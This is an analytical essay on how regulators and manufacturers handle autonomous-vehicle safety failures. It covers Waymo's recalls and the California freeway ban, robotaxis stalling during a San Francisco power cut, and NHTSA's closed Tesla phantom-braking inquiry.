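*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it. The repair may be incomplete, or another cause may produce the same behaviour. The count could also have risen even if each car had improved, because the fleet has grown and school districts now watch for such cases. NHTSA needs the number of school buses the cars met before and after the repair to tell these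 explanations apart.

Waymo acted after a single event on a flooded road. An empty car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. Perception had worked, but the software's response was wrong. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to exclude more places and weather conditions. A month later, several of its cars met floodwater in Atlanta. Fox Business cites a report that one of them needed recovery, and Waymo paused its service there. A flash flood can cover a road before it appears in a forecast or on a map, so exclusions can only reduce how often cars meet floodwater. NHTSA also told Waymo that its recall report lacked a final remedy and that it had to file an amended report.

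The case of the officer directing traffic is closer to perception. A car stopped at an officer's signal, then passing traffic hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The software needed to retain the instruction after the officer was out of view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo finished the update before it filed the recall, partly because it had been discussing the subject with NHTSA. The public learned of the defect more than six months after the crash.

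### The return of the construction-zone problem

Waymo's cars returned to the freeways after the June update. The filing dates the return to 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts it in July, perhaps because passenger rides resumed after the first driverless tests. The improvement did not last, and according to AutoSpies, Waymo's new filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

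The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on US Route 101 and another that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued tests with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said nobody had been hurt in the construction zones.

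The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways but let its street service continue. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the order as a change to the company's permit instead of a full suspension. State rules adopted in April 2026 allow such targeted restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). With these restrictions, the DMV can act early because it no longer has to weigh a freeway hazard against the loss of half a million weekly trips on ordinary streets.

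California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways even though the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). That rate mostly reflects ordinary driving, so a rare hazard to road workers hardly affects it until someone is hit. A failure that recurs after a repair is also stronger evidence than a first failure, because it shows that the company's tests missed the remaining problem.

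To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV has not published a required number of closures or an acceptable failure rate. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed the recall.

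### When many vehicles stop together

A power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. It said the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* instead says the cars stopped because they could not operate without working signals.

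Suppose 40 operators each need two minutes per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 600 cars send requests within ten minutes, the operators answer 200 and leave 400 cars standing. Clearing that queue takes another 20 minutes, even if no new requests arrive. On a normal day the same staff might be idle most of the time.

Large numbers of stopped cars can block fire engines and ambulances, yet each stop would be classed as cautious and harmless if events were counted per car. Authorities therefore need an indicator for the whole fleet, such as the number of stopped vehicles per district. The draft UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, but the published guidance example covers ordinary interactions such as joining a motorway or waiting to turn.

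During a power cut, a company can limit the number of cars in the area, or let them cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without confirmation if tests show that this is safe. An order to suspend the service can also leave cars stopped in traffic lanes. The company should let the cars finish their trips or leave the traffic lanes before the suspension takes effect, unless continuing is more dangerous than stopping.

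### Tesla's unexpected braking

In February 2022, after receiving about 300 complaints, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla cars that slowed down for no visible reason while a driver assistance function was engaged. Tesla released software updates early that year, and NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2026 without requiring a recall. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026).

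The last drop is unlikely to be due to chance. At the 2025 rate, NHTSA would have expected about ten reports by July 2026, and the probability of three or fewer would be about 1%. But the number of complaints depends on both how often the cars brake for no reason and how many owners complain. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) notes that complaints rose after Tesla removed radar in 2021 and after publicity about an earlier Tesla recall. Owners may since have become used to the braking or stopped using the function. Reports also kept falling for years after the updates, which suggests that something other than the updates contributed.

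The low severity makes the decision easier to defend. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph, stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and NHTSA saw little risk of rear-end collisions. For a more dangerous fault, fewer complaints would be weak evidence of a repair. Tesla's logs could have shown how often the cars slowed without an obstacle per million miles before and after each update. A similar fall in complaints would be even weaker evidence in the agency's low-visibility inquiry, because drivers who don't know they should have been warned cannot report the missing warning.

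### Who should decide

The manufacturer usually has the facts first. Waymo could exclude flood-prone roads within a day because it had the car's recordings and controlled the fleet. No authority could have investigated as quickly. But every restriction costs the company revenue and slows its growth. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported that Waymo was providing 500,000 trips a week in May 2026 and aiming for a million, and described freeway access as important for the company's expansion.

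Waymo has acted promptly in some cases and slowly in others. In spring, it restricted freeway driving within a day of each group of incidents. In autumn, incidents continued for more than five weeks before it suspended freeway rides, which it did on the same day as the DMV's order. Waymo may have learned of some of the autumn incidents late, or they may have looked minor at first. Outsiders cannot tell, because the dates and explanations in the recall filings come from the company.

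An authority loses no revenue when it restricts a fleet, but it often learns of a problem from a video or a complaint. In the police case, the footage had more than three million views, according to Freedom Bunker. Such material shows that a failure happened but not how many closures the fleet handled correctly. Without that number and the staff to analyse it, an authority may overreact to one striking video, or accept a repair because it cannot test the company's claims.

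The manufacturer should therefore be free to restrict its fleet at once, but should not decide alone when to lift a restriction after a repeated failure. The authority could set the conditions for lifting the restriction in advance, choose some of the test scenes itself, and require the manufacturer to report the number of encounters as well as failures. Perren and colleagues would reserve criminal prosecution for companies that mislead the regulator or withhold data, and use milder sanctions for other breaches. If a company expects punishment for every failure it reports, it has a reason to look for fewer of them.
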